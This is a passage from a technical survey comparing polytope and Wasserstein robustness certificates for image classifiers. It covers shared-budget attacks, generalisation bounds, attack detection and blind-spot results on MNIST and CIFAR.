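The networks also differed in how far an adversary moved the test images when the penalty on movement was fixed. The average transport cost varied by orders of magnitude between training methods and was lowest for WRM. Small moves indicate small gradients near the original images, as the first-order formula predicts. When Sinha and colleagues perturbed individual digits until each network failed, the WRM network's mistakes tended to look reasonable, because the altered image had come to resemble another digit. This impression comes from a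 handful of images, so it is weaker evidence than the error rates.

On MNIST, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the worst perturbation, so the average may include underestimates and is not a proven upper bound. Concavity is also hard to check. Sinha and colleagues suggest an approximate check that computes the matrix of second derivatives at each training point, but the proof needs strong concavity wherever the maximiser might be. The result therefore only nearly meets the theorem's conditions.

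### Larger budgets

Halving γ to about 0.18 allowed the adversary to make larger perturbations. The inner problem was then not strongly concave for over 10% of the data, and WRM's advantage over the other methods became less clear. Sinha and colleagues say that in this range their method is a heuristic like the others. They also found that, against a fixed adversary, each further cut in the training γ improved robustness less.

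WRM did worst against large ℓ∞ attacks. Sinha and colleagues compared it with networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. WRM matched these networks when the perturbation budget in training was small. When the budget was large, WRM did better on unperturbed images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against strong attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Their heuristic version of WRM for the ℓ∞ norm showed similar trends.

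The method also works outside classification. In a simulation where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps, robust training raised the average from 150 to 334 steps when the pole was twice as heavy as in training.

### Wasserstein training without smoothness

Later researchers have tried to drop the smoothness condition and set the budget directly. Bai and colleagues use a first-order approximation similar to the gradient formula above, which requires the loss to be Lipschitz but not its gradient. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), the same four researchers proposed adding the gradient term to the training loss. In 2025 they instead generated perturbed images with a multi-step attack whose budget applies to the whole dataset, and fine-tuned already robust networks on them.

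Their CIFAR-10 tests show how much an adversary gains from sharing its budget across images. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, kept 57.05% accuracy when the attack could change each image by at most 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. When the limit of 8/255 applied instead to the root mean square of the changes across the test set, accuracy fell to 42.99%. The second attack does not use its budget on images that the network already gets wrong, so it can make larger changes to images further from the decision boundary.

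Up to 20 epochs of fine-tuning raised the two figures to 59.99% and 50.53%. Accuracy under the shared-budget attack improved for all five networks that Bai and colleagues tested, but the three originally trained on extra data lost some accuracy under the per-image attack. The method is more flexible than WRM but provides no certificate, because these accuracies were measured against particular attacks and a first-order approximation gives no upper bound on the loss at a given budget.

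## Protecting each input versus protecting the average

Wong and Kolter's polytope certificate and Sinha and colleagues' Wasserstein certificate differ in what they protect, which networks they suit and how much computation they take:

| | Polytope certificate | Wasserstein certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | Each labelled example that passes the test | The average over a distribution |
| Adversary's limit | Each input moves by at most ε | Moves cost at most ρ on average |
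| Norm | Any ℓp norm (ℓ∞ in the first experiments) | Squared ℓ2, if the search is to be provably exact |
| Quantity bounded | Margin over each rival class, and hence the error | Expected loss |
| Activations | ReLU | Smooth units such as ELU |
| Where the proof holds | Any ε, but the bound loosens as ε grows | Any ρ, provided that γ > L; exact for the data only at the budget used, $\hat\rho$ |
| Training time, relative to ordinary training | 100 to 1,000 times (MNIST, exact bound) | 5 to 10 times |

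Both bounds stay valid at large perturbations but become weaker. The polytope bound may not certify any inputs, and the high γ that makes the surrogate computable also makes the Wasserstein bound's γρ term large.

Wong and Kolter remark that it is unclear how to translate the Wasserstein guarantee into the usual norm-bounded setting. One direction of the translation is straightforward, however.

### From a Wasserstein budget to a norm ball

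Suppose an attacker may move every example by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm. Each move costs at most ε² under the squared Euclidean cost, so the average cost is also at most ε². A distributional adversary with the budget ρ = ε² could therefore make exactly the same moves, and it may have better ones. Sinha and colleagues give the resulting chain of inequalities for a test set. Written in terms of ε, it is

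$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i)\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\epsilon^2}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\epsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i),$$

where $\hat P$ puts equal weight on the $n$ examples. The left-hand side is the average worst-case loss over norm balls, which adversarial training tries to minimise. The right-hand side is the Wasserstein certificate, so the certificate at ρ = ε² also bounds the average norm-ball loss at radius ε.

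This holds for the two-point dataset from the previous section, where the budget of 5/9 corresponds to a radius of about 0.745. A norm-ball attacker moves 1 to 1.745 and 3 to 3.745, for losses of 1.52 and 7.01 and an average of 4.27. The distributional adversary reaches an average loss of 4.44 by moving the first point a third of a unit and the second a full unit.

According to a formula in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, a norm-ball attacker with a small budget ε raises the average loss by about ε times the mean length of the gradient, and a distributional adversary with the same budget raises it by about ε times the root mean square length. In the example, the mean is 2 and the root mean square is √5 ≈ 2.24. The gap is much larger if only a few examples have steep losses. If the gradient has length 10 at one example in a hundred and zero at the others, the mean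 is 0.1 and the root mean square is 1.

The same chain holds for a dataset with a single example, where it bounds the worst loss in the ball around that example by $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\epsilon^2$. This gives 1.78 for the point 1 and 7.11 for the point 3, slightly above the true values of 1.52 and 7.01. The Wasserstein calculation therefore also gives a bound for each input. Sinha and colleagues mention using it to check how sensitive a network is at a particular sample, but the certificates they plot are averages.

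### Why the converse fails

A norm-ball guarantee at radius ε does not give a Wasserstein guarantee at ρ = ε², because the distributional adversary may spend its budget on a few examples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright work out the best strategy for an adversary that wants as many errors as possible on a finite dataset. It is the solution to a fractional knapsack problem:

1. Leave the examples that the classifier already gets wrong, since they cost nothing.
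2. Sort the rest by the cost of the cheapest change that leads to a mistake.
3. Move them across the decision boundary in that order until the budget runs out. The adversary may move only part of the last example's probability.

Suppose a classifier gets every example right, and each example lies 2ε from the nearest misclassified point. No attack within ε succeeds, so the norm-ball error is zero. A Wasserstein attack can move examples any distance, as long as the squared distance averaged over all examples is at most ε². Moving one example to a misclassified point takes a squared distance of 4ε², so the attack can move a quarter of them, and the Wasserstein error is 25%. If each example lies 1.1ε from the nearest misclassified point, the norm-ball error is still zero, but the Wasserstein error is 83%.

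Norm-ball certificates at many radii imply a distributional guarantee. No misclassified point lies closer to an image than the image's largest certified radius, so using these radii in the knapsack problem in place of the true distances gives an upper bound on the error. For example, suppose a classifier gets 1.8% of digits wrong and every other digit has a certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An adversary whose root-mean-square change is limited to 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm can move at most a quarter of the digits that far, so the error is at most about 27%.

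The two objectives can also favour different classifiers. Under the norm-ball objective, all classifiers that get every example right by a margin greater than ε are equally good. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that a small Wasserstein budget distinguishes between them. Among the classifiers with the fewest mistakes on the data, the best one maximises the smallest distance from a correctly classified example to a mistake. With a larger budget, the best classifier maximises the average distance over a certain share of the examples closest to a mistake.

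### From average loss to error rate

A user usually cares about errors, but the Wasserstein certificate bounds the loss. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, note that a misclassified example has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. This is the threshold below which Wong and Kolter's robust loss certifies an example, and the reason is the same. If the expected loss is at most $B$ under every allowed shift, then

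$$\text{error under any allowed shift}\;\le\;\frac{B}{\ln 2}.$$

A certified loss of 0.2 therefore allows an error rate of up to 29%. To match Wong and Kolter's certified error of 5.82% on MNIST, the certified loss would have to be about 0.04. (The comparison sets aside the different norms.)

The average also doesn't show which inputs are safe. In a test set of 10,000 images, a single image could have a loss of 2,000 without raising the average above 0.2. The polytope method bounds the margins directly, so it avoids the conversion and gives a separate result for each example.

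A high loss, however, need not mean a mistake. With ten classes, a network that scores the correct class barely above the other nine, which are tied, classifies the input correctly with a loss close to ln 10, or about 2.30. If it instead scores the correct class just below one other class and far above the rest, it misclassifies the input, but its loss is only about 0.69. Le and colleagues prove by construction that, for any positive radius, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the classifier with no robust error has a higher worst-case cross-entropy than the one with a robust error close to 100%.

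Le and colleagues' theorem covers norm balls as well as Wasserstein budgets, so minimising Wong and Kolter's robust loss may also favour the wrong network, although the certified error computed afterwards remains valid. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which, under their attacks, one network had lower error but higher cross-entropy than the other. Some of these comparisons used a single image chosen to show the effect.

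### From ℓ∞ to ℓ2

Wong and Kolter's MNIST result is for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and changing all of them by 0.1 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length

$$0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8.$$

The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball has a radius equal to 30% of the average ℓ2 norm of an MNIST image. The matching Wasserstein budget is ρ = 7.84.

Sinha and colleagues show the radius that WRM achieved only as a line in a plot. But their penalty, γ ≈ 0.37, limits the radius at which the certificate can be informative. Cross-entropy is never negative, so neither is the surrogate, and the certificate at radius 2.8 is at least γρ ≈ 2.9. Dividing by ln 2 gives an error bound of over 400%.

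The bound falls below 100% only if γρ < ln 2, which requires ρ < 1.88, or a radius below 1.37. The surrogate lowers this limit further. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.37 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only 0.049, about half of Wong and Kolter's radius. A smaller γ would reduce the first term, but the inner problem already failed to be strongly concave for 2% of the training images, and this share grows as γ falls.

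The conversion is just as unfavourable in the other direction. An ℓ2 attacker may put the whole change into one pixel, so the largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 also has radius 0.1. Wong and Kolter's certificate therefore does not cover every ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.2, although it does cover one of length 2.8 spread evenly over all the pixels.

There is no obviously fair way to match perturbation sizes across norms in experiments. When Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, they took the largest pixel change in each of WRM's perturbations and set ε to the average. This made ε relatively large, because ℓ2 adversaries tend to concentrate their changes on a subset of the pixels.

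### The W∞ ball and ordinary adversarial training

The two kinds of adversary belong to one family, indexed by a number $p\ge1$. If $d$ is the distance that a transport plan moves each example, the $p$-Wasserstein distance is

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb E_M\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Taking the $p$-th root turns the budget back into a length. Sinha and colleagues use $p=2$, and their ρ is the square of the $W_2$ radius. As $p$ grows, long moves count for more, and in the limit $W_\infty$ depends only on the longest move. A $W_\infty$ adversary with radius ε may therefore move every example by up to ε, which is the norm-ball rule.

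Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, states this precisely for a finite dataset. The worst expected loss in a $W_\infty$ ball of radius ε is at least the average worst-case loss over norm balls of radius ε, and at most the same average over balls that are larger by any positive amount. Training against a $W_\infty$ adversary is thus ordinary adversarial training. Moreover, $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, so an adversary with a smaller $p$ can make every shift available to one with a larger $p$. If $R_p(\epsilon)$ is the worst expected loss at radius ε, then

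$$R_\infty(\epsilon)\le R_2(\epsilon)\le R_1(\epsilon).$$

For the two-point data at radius 0.745, $R_\infty$ is 4.27, $R_2$ is 4.44 and $R_1$ is infinite. The last is infinite because the $W_1$ adversary can move a tiny share of the probability at 3 very far. The $W_1$ distance grows in proportion to how far that share moves, but the loss grows with the square of that movement.

Error rates can't be infinite, but they follow the same order. If every example is at a distance $r>\epsilon$ from the nearest mistake, the adversary can move a share $(\epsilon/r)^p$ of them far enough to be misclassified. At $r=2\epsilon$, this share is half for $p=1$ and a quarter for $p=2$, and it shrinks to zero as $p$ grows.

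### Attacks with a shared budget

Like the TRADES network described earlier, other networks trained to withstand norm-ball attacks are vulnerable to attacks with a shared budget. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers, against AutoAttack, a standard combination of norm-ball attacks, and against a $W_2$ attack with the same radius. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, their average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack and 45.46% under the $W_2$ attack. With an ℓ2 radius of ½, it was 75.78% under AutoAttack and 61.69% under the $W_2$ attack.

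In the same paper, the drop appeared only when the attack maximised a different loss. The ℓ∞ version of the $W_2$ attack left 61.32% accuracy with cross-entropy and 79.00% with another standard attack loss. Both figures are higher than under AutoAttack, even though a $W_2$ adversary is allowed to use any norm-ball attack. Both losses keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack uses up budget on it needlessly. The replacement loss is constant for misclassified images.

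For the five networks in their 2025 follow-up, Bai and colleagues measured 57% to 71% accuracy under norm-ball attacks and 43% to 53% under $W_2$ attacks, which share one perturbation budget across all inputs. The networks trained on extra data were more accurate under both attacks than those trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but by a smaller margin under $W_2$ attacks.

Le and colleagues have since found stronger attacks, so these accuracies are probably too high. Earlier attacks replaced each image with a single perturbed version. Le and colleagues collect several candidates per image and solve a linear program to decide how much of each image's probability to move to each candidate. They also refine the candidates by repeatedly halving the interval between a correctly classified image and a misclassified one. This finds a misclassified image closer to the original, which uses less of the perturbation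 budget.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the earlier $W_2$ attack left 46.71% accuracy. Building the candidates from that attack and reallocating the probability reduced this to 31.42%, and Le and colleagues' own search for nearby mistakes reduced it to 25.19%. The lowest accuracies that any of their attacks found, for one network per dataset, were:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | No attack | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
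|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The true worst-case accuracies can only be lower. The large drop from $W_\infty$ to $W_2$ means that, for many images, these networks classify every point in the ball correctly but make mistakes not far outside it.

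### Bounds without smoothness

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, so a guarantee needs a lower bound. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* proposes lower bounds that take about a fiftieth as long to compute as an attack. They rely on the first-order formula, so they are accurate only for small budgets. For norm-ball attacks at 8/255, the proposed lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under attack, so it was not valid.

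Chu proposes a true upper bound on the expected loss that requires neither a smooth loss nor a small budget. Let $\Delta(t)$ denote the largest rise in loss that can result from moving any single example in the dataset by at most distance $t$. The bound uses the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph of $\Delta(t)$ against $t^p$. The height of this curve at $\epsilon^p$ bounds the rise in expected loss that a $W_p$ adversary can cause.

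On the two-point data with $p=2$, the steeper example determines $\Delta(t)=3t+t^2/2$, which is already concave as a function of $t^2$. The bound is 2.5 + 2.51 = 5.01, while the exact value is 4.44. The first-order estimate of 4.17 was closer but too low to be a guarantee. Chu's bound is loose here because it treats both points as being as sensitive as the steeper one.

For a deep network, finding $\Delta$ exactly requires solving the hard norm-ball problem at every radius. Chu therefore replaces it with a score computed layer by layer, which also applies to networks with non-smooth units. On a regression task with real data, the score gave tighter bounds than the usual ones based on a global limit on the network's slope.

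### Changes outside the ball

Many harmless-looking changes to an image are large in every norm used so far. Shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels along its edge white. These pixels can change by as much as 1, ten times the ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, yet the digit looks the same. The printed glasses used to evade face recognition also change some pixels greatly. A ball large enough to contain such images would also contain many that no person could recognise, and no classifier could be robust throughout that ball.

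A more realistic set of allowed changes would be harder to certify against. Wong and Kolter expect such sets to be highly non-convex. For example, the rotated copies of an image form a curved path through the space of pixel values, which has no formula as simple as the dual norm.

A Wasserstein budget limits the average change across inputs, so it allows large changes to a few of them. Turning a 5 × 5 patch of an image from black to white has a transport cost of 25, so an adversary with ρ = 1 could do it to 4% of the images. The certificate bounds only the average loss under this attack, and the network may misclassify all of those images.

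Sinha and colleagues themselves doubt that ℓ∞ defences are of much value against large, visible perturbations. They contrast these perturbations with attacks under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the total change across all pixels and so lets an attacker concentrate that change on a critical part of the image.

### Rounding and unfinished searches

Both proofs assume exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a network's margins, but they can accumulate over the many products and sums in the polytope bound. Wong and Kolter's condition, $J\ge0$, makes no allowance for these errors, so it can be met by a computed $J$ barely above zero when the exact value is negative.

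A strict implementation would round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or require $J$ to exceed a proven limit on the accumulated rounding error. Even then, the proof would apply to an idealised network that computes without rounding. The deployed network does round, and two computers that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different scores.

For the Wasserstein certificate, stopping the inner search early is likely to matter more than rounding, because it makes the surrogate too low. Strong concavity provides a correction. By the inequality in the previous section, if the search stops at $z$, the true maximum of the adversary's objective $g$ satisfies

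$$\max_{z'}g(z')\;\le\;g(z)+\frac{\|\nabla g(z)\|_2^2}{2(\gamma-L)}.$$

In the two-point example, gradient ascent from 3 reached 3.936 after three steps, where the objective is 5.994 and its gradient is 0.192. The objective's curvature is 3, which replaces γ − L because the cost is 2-strongly convex. The correction is then $0.192^2/6\approx0.006$, and adding it to the objective gives a bound equal to the true maximum of 6. The correction applies only where the objective is strongly concave.

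## What the certificates say about unseen data

A proof of robustness for the training examples does not carry over to other examples, but those examples can have proofs of their own. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that a proof generally covers "some specific set of examples". *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) says that both defences provably improve robustness on the training set but "cannot practically guarantee non-trivial robustness on test data". This common summary is partly false, because the defender can certify a test set too.

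### Certifying test images

Training on the polytope bound lowers the robust loss on the training examples. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that they do not address generalisation, and they prove no limit on how much higher this loss may be on other examples. Certifying a test image does not require such a limit. The condition $J\ge0$ depends on the weights, the image, its label and ε, and its proof holds whether or not the image was in the training set. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, 9,418 of the 10,000 test images meet the condition, so no attack within that radius can cause more than 582 errors on this test set.

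As an estimate for the population that these images come from, the resulting 5.82% has a sampling error. If the images are independent draws from that population, and nobody used them to choose the network, the usual 95% interval is about ±0.5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a more cautious margin without any approximation. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

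$$p\;\le\;\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the certified error on $n$ test images and $p$ is the certified error on the population. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.2 points, so the population figure is at most about 7.0%.

The number of weights does not appear in this formula, because the weights do not depend on the test images. If a researcher picks the best of 100 networks by their results on the same test set, the margin grows to 1.9 points. The formula does not apply to the training images, because training fitted the weights to them.

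### Detecting attacks on unlabelled inputs

For an unlabelled input, Wong and Kolter compute $J$ with the predicted class in place of the correct one. If $J\ge0$ for every rival of the predicted class, the system accepts the input, and otherwise it raises an alarm. They prove that this check has no false negatives. Let $x^\star$ be an image that the network classifies correctly, and let $x$ be an altered version within ε that it gets wrong. Leaving exact ties aside, the argument is short:

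1. Suppose that the system accepts $x$, for which the network predicts $\hat y$. Then the network predicts $\hat y$ for every input within ε of $x$.
2. The original $x^\star$ is within ε of $x$, because distance is the same in both directions. So the network also predicts $\hat y$ for $x^\star$.
3. But the network classifies $x^\star$ correctly, and $\hat y$ is the wrong class. This is a contradiction, so the system must raise an alarm at $x$.

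The ball in this proof is centred on the altered image, so the system does not need to know the original.

The check also raises false alarms on between 4.02% and 5.82% of the unaltered MNIST test images. The lower figure is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but cannot certify, all of which trigger an alarm. The upper figure adds the 1.80% that the network misclassifies, since every remaining image has a certificate for its correct class and passes. How many of the misclassified images trigger an alarm depends on how close they are to a decision boundary. Wong and Kolter observe that they tend to be closer to one than correctly classified images are, so the check probably catches many of them.

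The system may not catch every misclassified image, because a certified prediction can be wrong. If the network classifies a badly written 4 and every image in the ball around it as a 9, the system accepts the image. The detection theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the network classifies the original image correctly.

The theorem does, however, limit undetected errors. An attacker can cause a wrong answer without raising an alarm only by starting from an image that the network already misclassifies. Such images make up 1.80% of the MNIST test set, well below the certified error of 5.82%. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the corresponding figures are 21.73% and 34.53%.

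Attackers can still trigger false alarms. Most correctly classified MNIST images have a certified radius of around 0.1, so many only just pass the check. A small perturbation towards the decision boundary could make such an image fail, even if the prediction remains correct. The 5.82% limit on false alarms applies only to unaltered images, and the rate under attack could be much higher.

### A population theorem for WRM

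Sinha and colleagues do have a theorem that leads from training data to the population. Suppose that the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. Then, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of $n$ training examples,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\eta_n(t)$$

for all weights θ, all budgets ρ and all γ ≥ 0 at once. The first two terms are the certificate for the training set, and $\eta_n(t)$ allows for sampling error:

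$$\eta_n(t)=\gamma b_1\sqrt{\frac Mn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal F,Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of loss functions the network can produce as its weights vary. The covering number $N(\mathcal F,Mu)$ is the size of the smallest collection of functions such that every member of $\mathcal F$ is within $Mu$ of one of them at every input. A more flexible network has a larger covering number.

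The proof starts from the duality bound, which holds for the population as well as for a sample. It then shows that the average surrogate on the training set is close to its population average. For one fixed network this is easy, because the surrogate also lies between $-M$ and $M$, so no single example can change the average much. But training chooses the weights using the data, so the average surrogate on the training set may be well below its population average. The theorem therefore uses a bound that holds for all possible weights at once, and this bound depends on the covering number.

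For a network with $d$ parameters whose loss changes by at most $K$ times any change in the weights, the theorem gives

$$\eta_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,(KD+M_0)}{n}}+b_2(KD+M_0)\sqrt{\frac tn},$$

where $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed weights and $M_0$ bounds the loss at one reference setting of the weights.

This is where the guarantee becomes too weak to use. With 4 × 4 filters, Wong and Kolter's MNIST network has 166,406 parameters, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. For a smooth network of that size,

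$$\sqrt{\frac dn}=\sqrt{\frac{166{,}406}{60{,}000}}\approx1.7,$$

before multiplying by any constants. A certified loss implies an error rate below 100% only if it is less than ln 2, or about 0.69, so this term alone makes the bound uninformative. If the constants were all 1, it would take about 350,000 images to bring the term down to 0.69. To bring it down to 0.04, the certified loss that would match an error of 5.82%, would take over 100 million. The real constants are likely to be much larger than 1, because $KD$ bounds how much the loss can change across the whole set of allowed weights.

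Sinha and colleagues concede that these bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave the sampling term out of the certificates they plot. They regard the theorem as reassurance that the method works given enough data, and suggest that margin-based bounds could replace the covering numbers. One could presumably prove a similar theorem for the polytope method's robust loss, but it would have the same weakness if it also relied on covering numbers.

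A second theorem concerns the adversary's budget. On the training set, the penalised adversary uses an average transport cost of $\hat\rho$. If γ > L and the inputs are bounded, then under mild further conditions, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_\theta\Big|\hat\rho(\theta)-\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[c(T_\gamma(\theta;Z),Z)\big]\Big|\;\le\;4B\sqrt{\frac{t+\log N(\Theta,r)}{n}}.$$

$B$ is a constant, and $N(\Theta,r)$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the set of allowed weights, where $r$ is proportional to γ − L. Each worst perturbation moves smoothly as the weights change, so checking a finite set of weights is enough for the proof.

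Sinha and colleagues describe this theorem as showing that the level of robustness achieved in training generalises. More precisely, the same adversary would perturb new data by about as much, on average, as it perturbs the training data. The theorem does not imply that the loss on new data is low, and its error term again grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$.

### Using a test set with the Wasserstein certificate

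Sinha and colleagues also propose computing the certificate on labelled test data. As with the polytope method, using a test set avoids the covering number, and an ordinary sampling argument extends the result to the population. If γ is fixed in advance and the loss always lies between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.12 to the bound for 10,000 test examples, however many weights the network has.

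Without labels, one can use predicted classes, as in the polytope check. By the previous section's bounds for a single example, the prediction $\hat y$ for an input $x$ cannot change within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε if

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x,\hat y))+\gamma\epsilon^2<\ln2.$$

The detection argument then works as before, but it requires the search for the worst perturbation to succeed at the new input. With the MNIST setting of γ ≈ 0.37, the condition can hold only for radii below 1.37.

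### How large the gap is in practice

Certifying a test set shows how well a network does on unseen data, but the result may be poor. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) trained networks with both defences and measured robustness on training and test data to learn whether robust training makes it easier to identify the images a network was trained on.

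Song and colleagues trained WRM with ReLU networks and Sinha and colleagues' heuristic for ℓ∞ penalties, and they acknowledge that no guarantee applies to this combination. The WRM figures below are accuracies under PGD. For the polytope method, Song and colleagues report both accuracy under PGD and verified accuracy, which is 100% minus the certified error.

| Dataset and ε | Training method | Accuracy measured | Training data | Test data | Gap, in points |
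|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face, 8/255 | PGD | under PGD | 99.00% | 77.63% | 21.4 |
| Yale Face, 8/255 | WRM, adapted to ℓ∞ | under PGD | 83.26% | 55.06% | 28.2 |
| Yale Face, 8/255 | polytope | under PGD | 98.53% | 83.66% | 14.9 |
| Yale Face, 8/255 | polytope | verified | 96.37% | 68.87% | 27.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | under PGD | 96.91% | 68.06% | 28.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | WRM, adapted to ℓ∞ | under PGD | 67.63% | 51.61% | 16.0 |
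| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | polytope | under PGD | 65.77% | 65.36% | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | polytope | verified | 61.77% | 61.45% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | under PGD | 96.08% | 46.61% | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRM, adapted to ℓ∞ | under PGD | 40.56% | 25.92% | 14.6 |

The Yale Face dataset contains photographs of 38 people under varied lighting, with 1,900 images for training and 514 for testing. The polytope network has a certificate for almost every training image but only just over two thirds of the test images. The sampling error on the test set is about ±4 points, so the 27.5-point gap between training and test is too large to be due to chance.

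The gap comes partly from the bound and partly from the network. Verified accuracy is only 2.2 points below accuracy under PGD on the training images, but 14.8 points below it on the test images. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures on each set, so it falls by at least 12.7 points and at most 29.7 from training to test data. Training probably tightens the relaxation mainly around the training images, which would explain why verified and PGD accuracy differ more on new ones.

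On Fashion-MNIST, the polytope network has almost no gap between training and test performance, but only because it does poorly on the training data too. Even without an attack, it classifies just 75.13% of the training images and 74.29% of the test images correctly, so a small gap does not by itself indicate a good defence.

The adapted WRM also lacks robustness on its training data. On CIFAR-10, it classifies every unperturbed training image correctly but only 40.56% of them under PGD, so most of its weakness does not come from poor generalisation. This may be because penalising the perturbation does not train the network against every point in a ball of fixed radius. These networks violate the conditions of the theory, so the figures are poor evidence of how WRM would perform with smooth units and small ℓ2 budgets.

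Song and colleagues could not run the polytope method on the large CIFAR-10 network in the table, so they trained a smaller residual network on a fifth of the training set, or 10,000 images:

| ε | Test accuracy without attack | Verified accuracy, training data | Verified accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 73.10% | 99.99% | 68.18% |
| 0.5/255 | 69.29% | 99.97% | 60.89% |
| 1/255 | 63.96% | 98.61% | 50.74% |
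| 1.5/255 | 60.97% | 90.19% | 44.23% |

With so few training images, even the ordinarily trained network has only 71.80% test accuracy, so much of the gap at the smallest radius is ordinary overfitting. The gap widens as ε grows. At 1/255, the network is provably robust on almost all of its training images but on only about half of the test images.

These gaps also help an attacker infer whether an image was in the training set. The attacker guesses that it was if the network's worst-case confidence in the correct class is high. On Yale Face, this attack is right 64.48% of the time against the polytope network, compared with 55.85% for the best such attack on an ordinary network and 50% for random guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, where the polytope network has no gap, the attack is right only 50.45% of the time.

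### When the test images look slightly different

The population estimate of 5.82% assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the test set. Zhang and colleagues changed that distribution slightly by reducing the contrast of the test images, sometimes also brightening them, and then searched for adversarial examples around the changed images. They use the term "blind spots" for images that people and the network both classify correctly but around which the network is not robust.

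In the strongest version of the change, black becomes a dark grey of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and white stays white. The results on MNIST were:

| Network | Attack radius | Images | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | ℓ∞, 0.1 | original | 97.5% | 2.15% |
| Polytope | ℓ∞, 0.1 | background at 0.05 | 97.5% | 28.5% |
| Polytope | ℓ∞, 0.1 | background at 0.1 | 97.4% | 86.35% |
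| WRM | ℓ2, 2 | original | 98.7% | 12.2% |
| WRM | ℓ2, 2 | background at 0.05 | 98.6% | 36.15% |
| WRM | ℓ2, 2 | background at 0.1 | 98.4% | 58.9% |

Neither proof fails here. Turning the background grey changes no pixel by more than 0.1, so the changed image is still inside the ball that the polytope certificate covers, which helps explain why accuracy hardly drops. The attack then changes pixels by up to another 0.1, so the final image can be 0.2 away from the original. If an adversarial example lies within 0.1 of the grey image, the grey image itself cannot be certified at that radius. For the WRM network, the grey background alone is an ℓ2 change of roughly 2.5, well beyond the radius of 1.37 at which its certificate could still limit the error rate.

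But if the grey digits count as ordinary inputs, as they might after a change of scanner, the certified error on the old test set is a very poor guide to the error on the new inputs. The defender would have to collect labelled images from the new source and recompute the certified error. The change would also show up in the unlabelled check as a sharp rise in the share of inputs that trigger an alarm.

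Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to distance from the training data. They measured how far each test image lies from its nearest training images, using the values in a network's later layers instead of raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often against test images that were further away, both for a small polytope network and for PGD training. This is a correlation, and unusual images may simply be harder to classify robustly. Nor could the blind spots be reliably identified by this distance, since the changed digits were hardly further from the training set than the originals.

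### Why robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the gap can arise with any training method. Its main example has two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. An input with $d$ pixels is the class's mean image, $y\theta^\star$, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel. The mean image has length $\sqrt d$, so its typical pixel has size 1, while $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Each pixel is therefore a weak clue to the class, but there are many of them.

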